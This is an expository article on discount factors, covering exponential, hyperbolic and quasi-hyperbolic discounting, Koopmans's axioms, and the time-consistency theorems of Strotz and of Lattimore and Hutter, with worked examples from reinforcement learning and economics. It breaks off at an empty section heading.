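# Exponential discounting, time-inconsistent preferences and state-dependent discount factors

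## What does a discount factor do?

A discount factor is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much a future reward counts today. An agent with discount factor γ (gamma) multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 35 now. Economists use this formula to model saving, borrowing and other trade-offs between present and future. Computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

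### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the latest transition. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which the reward is a bounded function R(s,a) of the state s and the action a, and a single fixed discount factor γ below 1 applies to every transition.

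A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given the state or the history. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of all the rewards that follow. This sum has a convenient structure, because everything after the first reward is itself a discounted sum that starts one step later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, writes it as G = r + γG′, where G′ is the sum from the next step onward. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

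V(s) = r + γE[V(s′)]

Here r is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. Each state has one such equation, so a task with ten states needs only ten equations, even if it never ends.

Suppose a factory has one machine, which is either working or broken. The manager can run a working machine gently, which earns 10 per step and does no damage, or run it hard, which earns 14 but breaks it half the time. Repairing a broken machine takes one step and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the value of always running the machine gently solves V = 10 + 0.9V, so V = 100. For always running it hard there are two equations, one for the working machine (W) and one for the broken machine (B):

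W = 14 + 0.9(0.5W + 0.5B)
B = 0 + 0.9W

The solution is W ≈ 96.6 and B ≈ 86.9, so gentle running is better. If the machine and the payments stay the same but the weight on the future falls to γ = 0.5, hard running is better, worth 22.4 compared with 20 for gentle running. The two policies tie at γ = 0.8.

The manager can find the best policy without comparing whole policies. In the best policy, the action in each state maximizes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, given the values of the states that follow. At γ = 0.9, running hard for one step and gently for ever after is worth 14 + 0.9(0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90) = 99.5. Always running gently is worth 100, so the manager gains nothing by running hard even once.

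Discounting also makes these equations easy to solve by repetition. If the first guess for the value of gentle running is 0, repeatedly putting the latest guess into the right-hand side of V = 10 + 0.9V gives 10, 19 and 27.1, and the error falls from 100 to 90, 81 and 72.9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the Bellman operator (the step that turns one guess into the next) is a contraction. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, whatever the first guess was.

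### Four discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight an agent now puts on a reward t steps away. Exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting, uses one such function, d(t) = γ^t. In each case below, the agent applies the same function of delay at every date, so the discounting is time-invariant.

Hyperbolic discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means less patience. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, credit this form to the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor β reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight by δ. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968 to study altruism between generations, and Jon Elster first applied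 it to one person's decisions in 1979.

An agent with a fixed look-ahead of H steps counts the next H rewards in full and ignores the rest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that programs for two-player games often work this way because they search to a fixed depth. The window moves forward with the agent, whereas with a fixed deadline fewer steps remain after every move. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, call the moving version receding-horizon control.

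| Discount function | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 10 | Delay 50 | Sum over all delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.349 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.020 | infinite |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.451 | 0.299 | 0.038 | 10.5 |
| Fixed look-ahead, H = 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the exponential row, each weight is 90 percent of the one before it. The hyperbolic weight falls by half in the first step, by about 8 percent between delays 10 and 11, and by about 2 percent between delays 50 and 51. It is well below the exponential weight at delay 10 but almost four times as large at delay 50. Because the proportional fall from one more step of waiting depends on how far away that step is, a hyperbolic agent's ranking of two dated rewards can change merely because both have come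 nearer.

The last column matters for tasks that never end. With three of the functions, a constant reward of 1 per step has a total value of about 10, although the functions spread the weight very differently. The hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit. Lattimore and Hutter therefore mention a variant that raises 1 + kt to a power slightly above 1, which keeps nearly the same shape and has a finite sum.

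### How the size of γ changes a decision

The simplest case is a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in five steps. The later reward is worth 2γ⁵, which equals 1 when γ is the fifth root of one half, about 0.871. An agent with γ = 0.8 values the later reward at 0.66 and takes the immediate reward, while an agent with γ = 0.9 values it at 1.18 and waits.

Raising the discount factor γ can make an agent choose an option, and raising it further can make the agent give that option up. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example in which one branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its value is 50γ − 50γ², which is small when γ is near 0, because the agent hardly counts the gain, and when γ is near 1, because the loss almost cancels the gain. The branch is better than an immediate reward of 8 only when γ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

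A common way to interpret γ is through the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is the sum of all the weights and so also the value of receiving a reward of 1 on every step forever. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the value of a constant reward R as R/(1−γ), which is 10 for R = 1 and γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as a rule of thumb for how many steps count towards the return.

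The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a loose rule. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, but about 37 percent of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a more exact measure, the number of steps after which at most a chosen fraction ε of the weight remains. For ε = 0.01, this is 44 steps when γ = 0.9 and 459 steps when γ = 0.99. A large reward beyond the effective horizon can still decide what the agent does.

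Small changes in γ have large effects when γ is near 1. Moving from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the effective horizon from 100 to about 111 steps, so the value of a constant perpetual reward rises by about 11 percent. Moving from 0.900 to 0.901 raises it by only 1 percent. The effect depends on the proportional change in 1−γ, so rounding γ to two decimal places can hide a substantial difference between two agents.

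The appropriate discount factor γ also depends on how long a step lasts. Murphy's example has steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.95, for an effective horizon of 20 steps, or 2 seconds. If an engineer shortens the steps to 0.05 seconds without changing γ, the horizon shrinks to 1 second. To keep the same discounting per second, the engineer must replace 0.95 with its square root, about 0.975. If the reward represents a rate of income, the engineer must also adjust the reward on each step, since there are now twice as many steps. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) correctly describes γ as part of the objective and distinct from the physical sampling interval, but γ must change with the interval if the objective is to stay the same.

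### Reasons for discounting

The most familiar reason for discounting is impatience: people often want good things sooner. Frederick and colleagues use two terms to separate impatience from other motives. "Time preference" is the preference for immediate over delayed utility (roughly, satisfaction or well-being). "Time discounting" covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen and the expectation that one's tastes will change. Economists often express impatience as a discount rate ρ, with γ = 1/(1+ρ), so γ = 0.9 means a rate of about 11 percent per step.

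An agent with no impatience may still discount if the task could stop. Suppose the task has a constant chance 1−γ of ending after every step, with no rewards after that. The chance that it is still running t steps from now is γ^t, so a reward at that delay adds γ^t times its size to the expected total. In the factory example, a manager who values all dates equally but faces a 10 percent chance of closure after each step would expect to earn 100 in total from gentle running, the same total as discounting by 0.9 with no risk of closure.

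Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, express this risk as a hazard rate λ and obtain γ = e^(−λ), so a higher hazard means a smaller γ. They consider it a strong assumption that the hazard is constant and known to the agent. An agent that is unsure of the hazard should use a different discount function. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that a constant hazard is memoryless: an agent that has survived fifty steps faces the same risk on the next step as it did on the first. Machines that wear out do not satisfy this condition unless the state records their age.

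Interest gives a third reason, at least for money. Someone who can lend at 5 percent a year needs only about 61 dollars today to have 100 dollars in ten years. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, use this reasoning to derive the discount factor 1/(1+i), where i is the interest rate at which an agent can both borrow and lend. This factor prices money at different dates but doesn't measure how much the agent cares about what the money buys. A patient person and an impatient one who can both borrow and lend at the same rate should place the same value on a payment due on a given date.

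Finally, discounting keeps sums finite. Without it, earning 1 per step for ever and earning 2 per step for ever both add up to infinity, so the second does not have a higher total. If rewards are bounded, any γ below 1 solves this problem, so it is not a reason to choose one such γ over another. The problem does not arise in a task with a known end, where γ = 1 is acceptable. An alternative for endless tasks is to maximize the average reward per step. The average distinguishes 1 from 2, but it ignores any finite delay, so a policy that earns nothing for a million steps and 2 per step afterwards has a higher average than one that earns 1 per step from the start.

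Lattimore and Hutter also discuss omitting an explicit discount factor. The description of the environment then includes risks and the advantages of early payment, and the agent adds up its rewards without weighting them, provided the environment keeps the total finite. This approach allows more complicated attitudes to time than a list of weights does, but the designer loses an easy way to adjust how far ahead the agent looks. Practitioners value that control partly because γ also affects how stable learning is.

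The exponential formula entered modern economics through Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937). Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson used the formula to measure the utility of income. He imagined a person who spreads a sum of money over a period to maximize the integral of U(x)e^(−πt), where x is the rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the satisfaction it brings at that moment, and π is a constant discount rate. One could then infer U from the person's observed pattern of spending. The factor e^(−π) corresponds to γ.

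Samuelson wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximizes an integral of this form. The assumption requires that satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment, and that the person discount these satisfactions and add them up. Frederick and colleagues report that Samuelson also denied any connection between this utility and welfare. Economists nonetheless adopted the formula almost at once to describe behaviour and judge public policies. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

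## Which preferences over time does a fixed exponential discount represent?

Samuelson assumed the exponential formula without deriving it from anything simpler. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans began with a person's ranking of whole futures and looked for conditions on it that lead to discounting. A formula represents a ranking if it gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers the first.

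The options here are streams (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), with one certain outcome at each date, for ever. An outcome can be a sum of money, a meal or a state of health. The person compares all the streams from a single date, before any outcome arrives. An exponential discounter ranks them by

U = u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x. In a Markov decision process the reward takes the place of u(x).

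### Koopmans's theorem

Koopmans never specified which streams the person can rank, and his conditions can hold for every possible stream only if utility is bounded. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) corrected both faults in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. Their version uses the conditions below, plus the technical condition that for every stream there is a constant stream the person likes equally well.

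| Condition | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The person can compare any two streams, and the comparisons never go round in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Continuity | A small enough change in the outcomes cannot reverse a strict preference | Refusing any loss of safety, however tiny, for any amount of money |
| Sensitivity | Changing the first outcome alone sometimes matters | Ranking streams by their long-run average |
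| Separability of the first two dates | If two streams differ only at the first two dates, their ranking does not depend on what follows | Letting Wednesday's menu decide between two menus for Monday and Tuesday |
| Stationarity | If two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving the rest one date forward leaves their ranking unchanged | Hyperbolic discounting |
| Tail robustness | A strict preference between a stream and a constant one survives if, from some distant date on, the constant outcome replaces the rest of the stream | Ranking streams by the worst outcome that ever occurs |

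Suppose the ranking covers at least every stream that becomes constant after some date. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that the ranking then meets all these conditions exactly when the exponential formula represents it for some continuous, nonconstant u and some γ strictly between 0 and 1. The ranking determines γ uniquely, and it determines u except for the choice of zero and unit, as on a temperature scale.

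The proof first uses separability to obtain a sum. The ranking of outcomes at dates 1 and 2 does not depend on the rest of the stream. Stationarity extends this independence to dates 2 and 3, then to dates 3 and 4, and so on. Stationarity also makes the ranking of everything after a given date independent of what came before. A theorem William Gorman published in 1968 shows that preferences with these overlapping independences can be represented by a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, where the utility function may differ between dates.

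Stationarity then links these functions. Adding the same outcome to the front of every stream moves the existing outcomes one date later, so V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … ranks the streams. By stationarity, this ranking is the same as the one given by V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …. Two such sums that give the same ranking can differ only by added constants and a common positive scale factor. If every function is set to zero at the same outcome, the constants disappear, and each function is the previous one multiplied by the same positive number γ. Writing u for V₁ gives V₂ = γu, V₃ = γ²u and so on.

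It remains to show that γ is below 1. The value R of receiving one outcome for ever satisfies R = u + γR. If γ were 1, u would be 0 for every outcome, contrary to sensitivity. If γ were above 1, R would equal u/(1−γ), which falls as u rises. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe a person with such preferences, who prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefers endless bread to endless cake. Tail robustness rules this out because it would require endless bread to remain better than a very long run of cake followed by endless bread, whereas this person prefers any finite run of cake followed by endless bread.

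Impatience therefore follows from the other conditions when streams are endless, which was Koopmans's original point. If there is a last date, the sum is finite for any γ, so impatience must be a separate assumption.

Koopmans's main postulates of 1960 were weaker than the conditions in the table. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2009) explains that these postulates imply only a recursive form, U = W(u(x₁), U′), where U′ is the value of everything after the first date and W is some function that combines it with u(x₁). To get u(x₁) + γU′, Koopmans also had to assume separability of the first two dates.

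In *Recursive Utility*, Becker and Boyd (2002) discuss a recursive function, due to Epstein and Hynes, that is not an exponential sum. The function is U = g(U′ − 1), where U is the value of a plan, U′ is its value from the next date on, and g = e^(−u) is small when present consumption is good. The weight on the future is g, so it varies with consumption. Suppose a steady plan has g = 0.5 at both of the first two dates, and another plan has g = 0.6 and then 0.3. If g is 0.2 at every later date, the values are −0.8125 and −0.825, so the steady plan is better. If g is 0.5 at every later date, the values are −1 and −0.96, so the steady plan is worse. These preferences satisfy stationarity, but the first two dates are not separable from later ones.

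Becker and Boyd give an economic reason for not fixing the discount factor γ. With a fixed γ and a fixed interest rate, a consumer tries to save or borrow without limit unless impatience and interest match exactly. In a model with several such households, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital, and the others spend their wages servicing debt.

### Single rewards do not determine γ

In a choice between 10 today and 20 next year, each option is a single reward at a single date, not a stream of rewards. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein studied such choices in "Time Preference" (1982), and Manzini and Mariotti (2007) set out Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem for gains in *Choice Over Time*. An option (x, t) is a gain of x after a delay of t. The person has a consistent and continuous ranking of these options, prefers larger gains to smaller ones, and prefers to receive any positive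 gain sooner. Stationarity here means that a person indifferent between two dated gains stays indifferent when both move by the same number of time steps.

Under these conditions γ^t u(x) represents the ranking, with u increasing and u(0) = 0. But γ can be any number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. Raising positive numbers to a positive power p does not change their order, and

(γ^t u(x))^p = (γ^p)^t u(x)^p.

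The right-hand side is again an exponentially discounted utility, with γ^p in place of γ. Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, show that the power p = ln β / ln γ gives any desired discount factor β. If someone values a gain of x after t steps at 0.5^t x, raising that value to the power p ≈ 0.152 changes the discount factor to 0.9. The new formula, 0.9^t x^0.152, ranks every pair of dated gains in the same way. For example, 10 now and 20 one step later are both worth 10 under the original formula and about 1.42 under the new one.

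Manzini and Mariotti also take logarithms, which turns the value of a positive gain into w(x) − t for some increasing function w. Each step of delay subtracts 1, and the expression contains no discount factor. Choices between single gains reveal only how much larger a gain must be to make up for a longer wait.

Choices between streams of gains reveal more about preferences than choices between single gains, because the power of a sum is not the sum of the powers. Suppose Ann has u(x) = x and γ = 0.5, while Ben has u(x) = √x and γ = √0.5 ≈ 0.707. They agree about every choice between single gains. Suppose each can then choose either 20 at once or 10 at once plus 20 one step later. Ann is indifferent, since both options are worth 20 to her. Ben values the single payment at 4.47 and the two payments at 6.32, so he takes the two payments.

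We can calculate Ann's γ from her answers. She is indifferent between 10 now and 20 one step later, so u(10) = γu(20). She is also indifferent between 20 now and receiving both of those payments, so u(20) = u(10) + γu(20). Substituting the first equation into the second gives u(20) = 2u(10), so γ = 0.5.

Even where γ is unique, it does not measure patience by itself. Benoît and Ok compare a person with u(x) = x to a person with u(x) = √x and a lower discount factor. Suppose the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, and each person has 100 to spend over an endless future. The first person spends everything at the first date. The second spends 36 at the first date, 23 at the second and 15 at the third, because with square-root utility it is better to spend a little at every date than a lot at one. Inferring patience from behaviour therefore requires knowing something about u as well.

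### How much depends on stationarity?

A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values a reward of 10 now at 10 and a reward of 15 one step later at 7.5, so it prefers the smaller reward. If both rewards move ten steps further away, their values are 0.91 and 1.25, and the agent prefers the larger one. The agent makes both judgements today. Whether it will keep to its choice ten steps from now is a question of time consistency, which also depends on how it discounts then.

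Fishburn and Rubinstein also proved a theorem that replaces stationarity with a weaker condition, Thomsen separability, under which compensation for delay adds up. Suppose that getting y instead of x just makes up for waiting from date t to date s, and that getting z instead of y just makes up for waiting from date r to date t. Then getting z instead of x must just make up for waiting from r to s. With this condition, d(t)u(x) represents the ranking, where d can be any continuous, positive and decreasing discount function. For single gains, then, stationarity separates exponential discounting from hyperbolic discounting.

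The case for stationarity is disputed. Manzini and Mariotti find no strong justification for it, either as a description of people or as a standard of rationality, and they quote Fishburn and Rubinstein's own remark that they knew of "no persuasive argument" for it as a psychological assumption. Bleichrodt and colleagues find it exceptionally appealing because it is simple and has strong implications, though they agree that it is the condition most open to empirical challenge. Governments rely on exponential discounting, and *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* mentions uses that range from climate policy to the choice of materials for dams.

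One argument for a fixed exponential discount is that a planner choosing only what happens from tomorrow on can treat tomorrow as the first day. For the same reason, an agent in a Markov decision process can keep one value for each state, whatever the date. The argument is much weaker if today's outcome affects how good tomorrow's will be.

### Variety, habit and rising wages

Suppose someone eats one meal a day and likes a change. Over two days, with the same meals afterwards, this person prefers AB (meal A, then meal B) to AA, and prefers BA to BB. In the exponential formula the preference for AB over AA requires

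u(A) + γu(B) > u(A) + γu(A),

so u(B) must be greater than u(A). The preference for BA over BB requires

u(B) + γu(A) > u(B) + γu(B),

so u(A) must be greater than u(B). No positive γ makes both true. A different discount function would not help, and neither would a separate utility function for each day, since the second day's utility would still have to be higher for B than for A and higher for A than for B.

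This ranking violates stationarity as the table defines it, because removing a common first meal A leaves B ahead of A, while removing a common first meal B leaves A ahead of B. If stationarity holds for every possible first outcome, it includes a form of separability, which means that the ranking of later outcomes cannot depend on the first. The violation comes from this requirement and not from the length of the delay.

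Letting the state record the last meal solves the problem. A meal then earns a reward of 1 if it is the first or differs from the last one, and 0 if it is a repeat. With γ = 0.9, AB and BA are each worth 1.9, while AA and BB are each worth 1. The reward depends only on the latest transition, so it is a Markov reward. The outcomes are now "B after A" and "B after B" instead of "B". Koopmans's theorem does not cover them directly, because it assumes a ranking of all combinations of outcomes, and nobody can have "B after A" on consecutive days. The exponential formula still represents the person's ranking of every possible sequence of meals.

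Pitis gives a general way to build such states. Two histories count as the same new state if they end in the same original state and the agent ranks all future policies identically after both. For someone who only dislikes eating the same meal twice in a row, this yields one state per last meal. If someone wants to try all ten dishes on a menu before repeating any, the state must record which dishes are left, and there are 1,024 possible sets. In some tasks, the construction turns a finite number of states into infinitely many. It also does not guarantee that a single γ is enough when outcomes are uncertain.

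Habit causes the same difficulty. Becker and Boyd cite John Hicks, who objected in 1965 that how much people would give up now for more consumption at a later date should depend on what they plan to consume around that date. Suppose the satisfaction from consuming c is √(c − h/2), where h is the previous day's consumption, and γ = 0.9. Someone who consumes nothing on the first day prefers consuming 6 and then 14 over the next two days to consuming 10 on both (the total discounted values for those two days are 5.43 and 5.17). Someone who consumes 10 on the first day prefers 10 on both days to 6 and then 14 (4.25 and 3.98). A utility function that depends only on each day's consumption can't produce both choices, but one that also depends on a state recording the previous day's consumption can.

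A preference for improvement is hard to represent with a fixed exponential discount. Many people would choose wages that rise from 10 to 20 to 30 over wages that fall from 30 to 20 to 10. An exponential discounter with γ below 1 who values wages for their size always chooses the falling sequence. With γ = 0.9 and u(x) = x, the falling sequence is worth 56.1 and the rising one 52.3. A γ above 1 would reverse this choice, but the same person would then also want to delay a single bonus for as long as possible.

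If the state records the last wage, a penalty for falls alone can make the agent prefer the rising sequence. With a penalty of half the amount of every fall, the falling sequence is worth about 47.6 and the rising one is still worth 52.3. A reward proportional to every change, up or down, would not alter the ranking in an endless stream, because the discounted changes add up to (1−γ) times the sum of the discounted wages, apart from a constant.

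### Treating all dates alike

Some people object to any discounting, especially when the dates stand for generations. They want a ranking under which swapping the outcomes of finitely many dates makes no difference. Exponential discounting violates this condition, since a single reward of 1 is worth 1 at the first date and γ at the second.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that other formulas cannot fully solve the problem. Asheim and colleagues, who call this result the Diamond–Yaari impossibility, state that no continuous ranking of endless streams can both treat all dates alike and rank a stream higher whenever it improves at a single date. Continuous here means that changes that are small at every date do not abruptly change a stream's rank.

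A stream that contains every fraction from 0 to 1 exactly once, including 0 and 1, shows why. For any whole number n, we can rearrange the values at n+1 of its dates. The date that had 0 gets 1, the date that had 1 gets (n−1)/n, the date that had (n−1)/n gets (n−2)/n, and so on, until the date that had 1/n gets 0. If all dates count alike, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one. But one date has risen from 0 to 1, and no other date has lost more than 1/n. As n grows, these losses approach zero. By continuity, raising the 0 to 1 and changing nothing else does not make the stream better, even though it improves one date.

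Any solution has to give up some desirable property. The long-run average treats all dates alike, but no change at a single date affects it, so it fails Koopmans's sensitivity condition. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes Frank Ramsey's 1928 solution, which ranks only a limited set of eligible streams without discounting and shows that every other feasible stream is clearly worse. For example, if the best attainable level is 1, streams can be ranked by their total shortfall from 1. A stream with one 0 followed by 1 for ever has a shortfall of 1, so it is better than a stream with two 0s followed by 1 for ever, which has a shortfall of 2.

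There are ethical arguments for and against discounting. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page on the history of economic thought, treats sensitivity as protecting the present, because without discounting a planner could justify ruining one generation for a minute gain to all later ones. With γ = 0.9, a permanent gain that starts at the next date is worth nine times its per-date amount, so a gain of less than about 1.1 per date cannot justify a present loss of 10.

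Asheim and colleagues worry about the opposite case. If utility equals well-being and γ = 0.9, a stream that gives 30 to the present and 1 to every later generation is worth 39, while one that gives 20 to the present and 2 to every later generation is worth 38. Discounting favours the first stream, even though the present would still have ten times the well-being of every later generation under the second. Their equity condition forbids that ranking. They keep stationarity, give up the separability of the first two dates, and obtain rankings in which the well-being of the present counts only if the future is better off than the present.

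### What the formula allows

For outcomes that are certain, an agent with a fixed exponential discount can have:

- Any degree of patience, from a γ just above 0 to a γ just below 1. In a task with a last date, γ = 1 is possible too.
- Any continuous utility scale, bounded or unbounded, as long as every stream under comparison has a finite discounted sum. If consumption grows by 5 percent per step and utility is equal to consumption, γ must be below about 0.952.
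- Any reward that depends on what the state can record, such as the last meal, yesterday's consumption or the previous wage, provided that the agent adds up these rewards with the same γ after every state and action.

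## Why do other discount functions make an agent change its plans?

An agent that discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.2 per day, can choose between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days. Today the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 30) ≈ 14.3 and the 110 is worth 110/(1 + 0.2 × 31) ≈ 15.3, so the agent plans to wait for the 110. Thirty days later, the 100 is available immediately and is worth 100, while the 110 is still a day away and is worth 110/1.2 ≈ 91.7, so the agent takes the 100 if it is free to choose again.

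The agent has learned nothing new in those thirty days, and the payments have not changed. This change of ranking is called a preference reversal. Lattimore and Hutter use the same amounts in dollars and report that many people change their minds in this way. This agent's ranking changes when the 100 is five days away, when each payment is worth 50.

Exponential weights cannot produce a reversal. If the 100 is n days away, the value of the 110 divided by the value of the 100 is

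110γ^(n+1) / 100γ^n = 1.1γ,

and n has dropped out. An agent with γ above about 0.909 prefers the 110 at every distance, and an agent with a lower γ always prefers the 100.

The hyperbolic agent wants at least 2.9 percent more for waiting the extra day when the choice is thirty days away, and at least 20 percent more on the day itself. It therefore reverses its choice if the later payment is between 102.9 and 120, but not if the later payment is 200, which it prefers throughout.

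With quasi-hyperbolic weights of β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, an agent plans to wait for any later payment between about 105 and 211, and switches to the 100 only when it becomes immediate. A fixed look-ahead of ten steps, counting the current one, can cause the opposite switch, from the smaller payment to the larger. If 100 is nine steps away and 110 is ten steps away, the agent prefers the 100 because the 110 is beyond its look-ahead. One step later, both are within the look-ahead and the agent prefers the 110.

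### Strotz's theorem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked under what conditions a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep choosing it. In his standard case, a person has a fixed stock to consume over a period, with no uncertainty. The best plan equalizes the discounted benefit of one more unit at every date. As time passes, the person applies the same discount function from the new present and solves the problem again for whatever is left.

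Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three months and the utility of spending c in a month is the logarithm of c. The best plan divides the money in proportion to each month's discount weight. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is to spend 54.5, then 27.3, then 18.2. When the second month arrives, 45.5 is left and the weights on the two remaining months are 1 and 1/2. The new plan is to spend 30.3 and then 15.2, which moves 3 from the last month to the second. With exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the plan is 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3, and recalculating in the second month gives 28.6 and 14.3 again.

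Strotz proved that the old and new plans agree at every date only if the discount function is exponential, meaning that it falls at a constant proportional rate. In his example, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957 under exponential discounting, so someone who plans in 1956 how to divide consumption between those two years keeps the same plan in 1957.

The result extends beyond the simple example of a stock to cases where satisfaction depends on past consumption or on several goods at once, and to constraints of any complexity. The only requirement is that the present date affects the problem only by shifting the discount function forward. Allowing for habits or a taste for variety therefore does not make hyperbolic discounting consistent.

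Strotz did not think such a conflict with oneself was plainly irrational. In his view, it would be irrational to follow an old plan only because it was once the best one. But he thought a rational person should foresee the conflict and take it into account.

### Which weights keep an agent to its plan?

Strotz assumed that the person applies the same function of delay at every date. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, a later version of their 2011 paper, drop this assumption. They point out that children plan a few months ahead, or at most a few years, while adults also think about retirement. In their model, the agent can use a different list of weights at each date. Here d^j_t denotes the weight the agent uses at date j for a reward at date t, where the raised j is a label and not a power.

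An agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best under the discount weights it uses at one date are also best, for all remaining decisions, under the weights it uses at any other date. A policy can depend on the history, so an agent that responds to news as it had intended to is not changing its plan.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each date j, there is a positive number α_j such that

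d^j_t = α_j d^1_t for every date t from j onward.

The agent may multiply all its remaining weights by the same number as time passes, but must not change their proportions.

Such an agent is consistent. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The proof that only such agents are consistent uses a choice between two dated rewards. Offer the agent a reward of r at date s or a reward of q at a later date t, and pick the amounts so that the agent is indifferent at date 1:

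d^1_s r = d^1_t q.

A consistent agent must still be indifferent at date j. If it strictly preferred the reward at date s, one could raise q by a tiny amount. The agent would then strictly prefer q at date 1 and r at date j, which is a reversal. The same argument works if it strictly preferred the reward at date t. So d^j_s r = d^j_t q, and dividing one equation by the other gives

d^j_s / d^1_s = d^j_t / d^1_t.

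Both weights have therefore changed by the same factor. The same argument applies to date t and any other date with a positive weight, and it gives the same factor each time because every pair includes date t. A weight that starts at 0 must stay at 0.

The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 fails this test. Between day 0 and day 30, its weight on day 30 rises from 1/7 to 1, a factor of 7, while its weight on day 31 rises from 1/7.2 to 1/1.2, a factor of 6.

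Strotz's result follows if the agent is also time-invariant. Each weight then depends only on the delay, so d^j_t = d(t−j), and we can set d(0) = 1. Applying the theorem to dates 1 and 2 gives d(t−2) = α₂ d(t−1) for every t from 2 onward. Taking t = 2, 3 and 4 in turn gives

1 = α₂ d(1), d(1) = α₂ d(2), d(2) = α₂ d(3).

Each weight is the previous one divided by α₂. If γ = 1/α₂, then d(n) = γ^n.

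### Weights that belong to dates

Non-exponential weights do not cause reversals if each weight is tied to a calendar date. An agent can start with any list of weights for future dates and keep using it as time passes. By the theorem, such an agent is consistent, and every consistent agent that ranks plans by a weighted sum of rewards does the same, except that it may multiply all the weights by a common positive factor.

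An agent with a fixed lifetime that counts every reward up to step 50 in full and ignores everything later never has a reason to change its plan. An agent with a moving window, which counts only the next 50 steps, also gives each reward a weight of 1 or 0. But as the window moves, the agent starts counting rewards it had ignored, and these can make it change its plan.

In Strotz's example, someone may give extra weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because it is a birthday, and this weight stays the same as the date approaches. If the weight depends instead on how far away the date is, it will probably rise as the date gets closer.

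Even the hyperbolic formula is consistent if t in 1/(1 + 0.2t) is the date, counted from day 0, instead of the delay. On day 0 this agent prefers 100 immediately to 110 a day later, and it prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. On day 30 it still uses weights of 1/7 and 1/7.2 for those two days, so it waits for the 110 as planned. The agent becomes more patient over time, but its original plan already took this into account.

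Lattimore and Hutter discuss power discounting, a related rule in which the weight on date t is t^(−β), with β above 1. The agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. With β = 2, about half of the remaining weight lies within the next 100 steps at step 100, and within the next 1,000 at step 1,000.

A growing horizon can help an agent that has to learn. For example, a gambler may repeatedly choose among slot machines with unknown odds. With a fixed exponential discount, another experiment eventually stops being worthwhile, because most of its benefit would arrive too late to have much value. The gambler may then play an inferior machine forever, in which case the total loss compared with always playing the best machine grows in proportion to the number of plays. Lattimore and Hutter report that, under certain conditions, a more farsighted discount function can make the loss grow more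 slowly than the number of plays.

### Stationarity, time-invariance and time consistency

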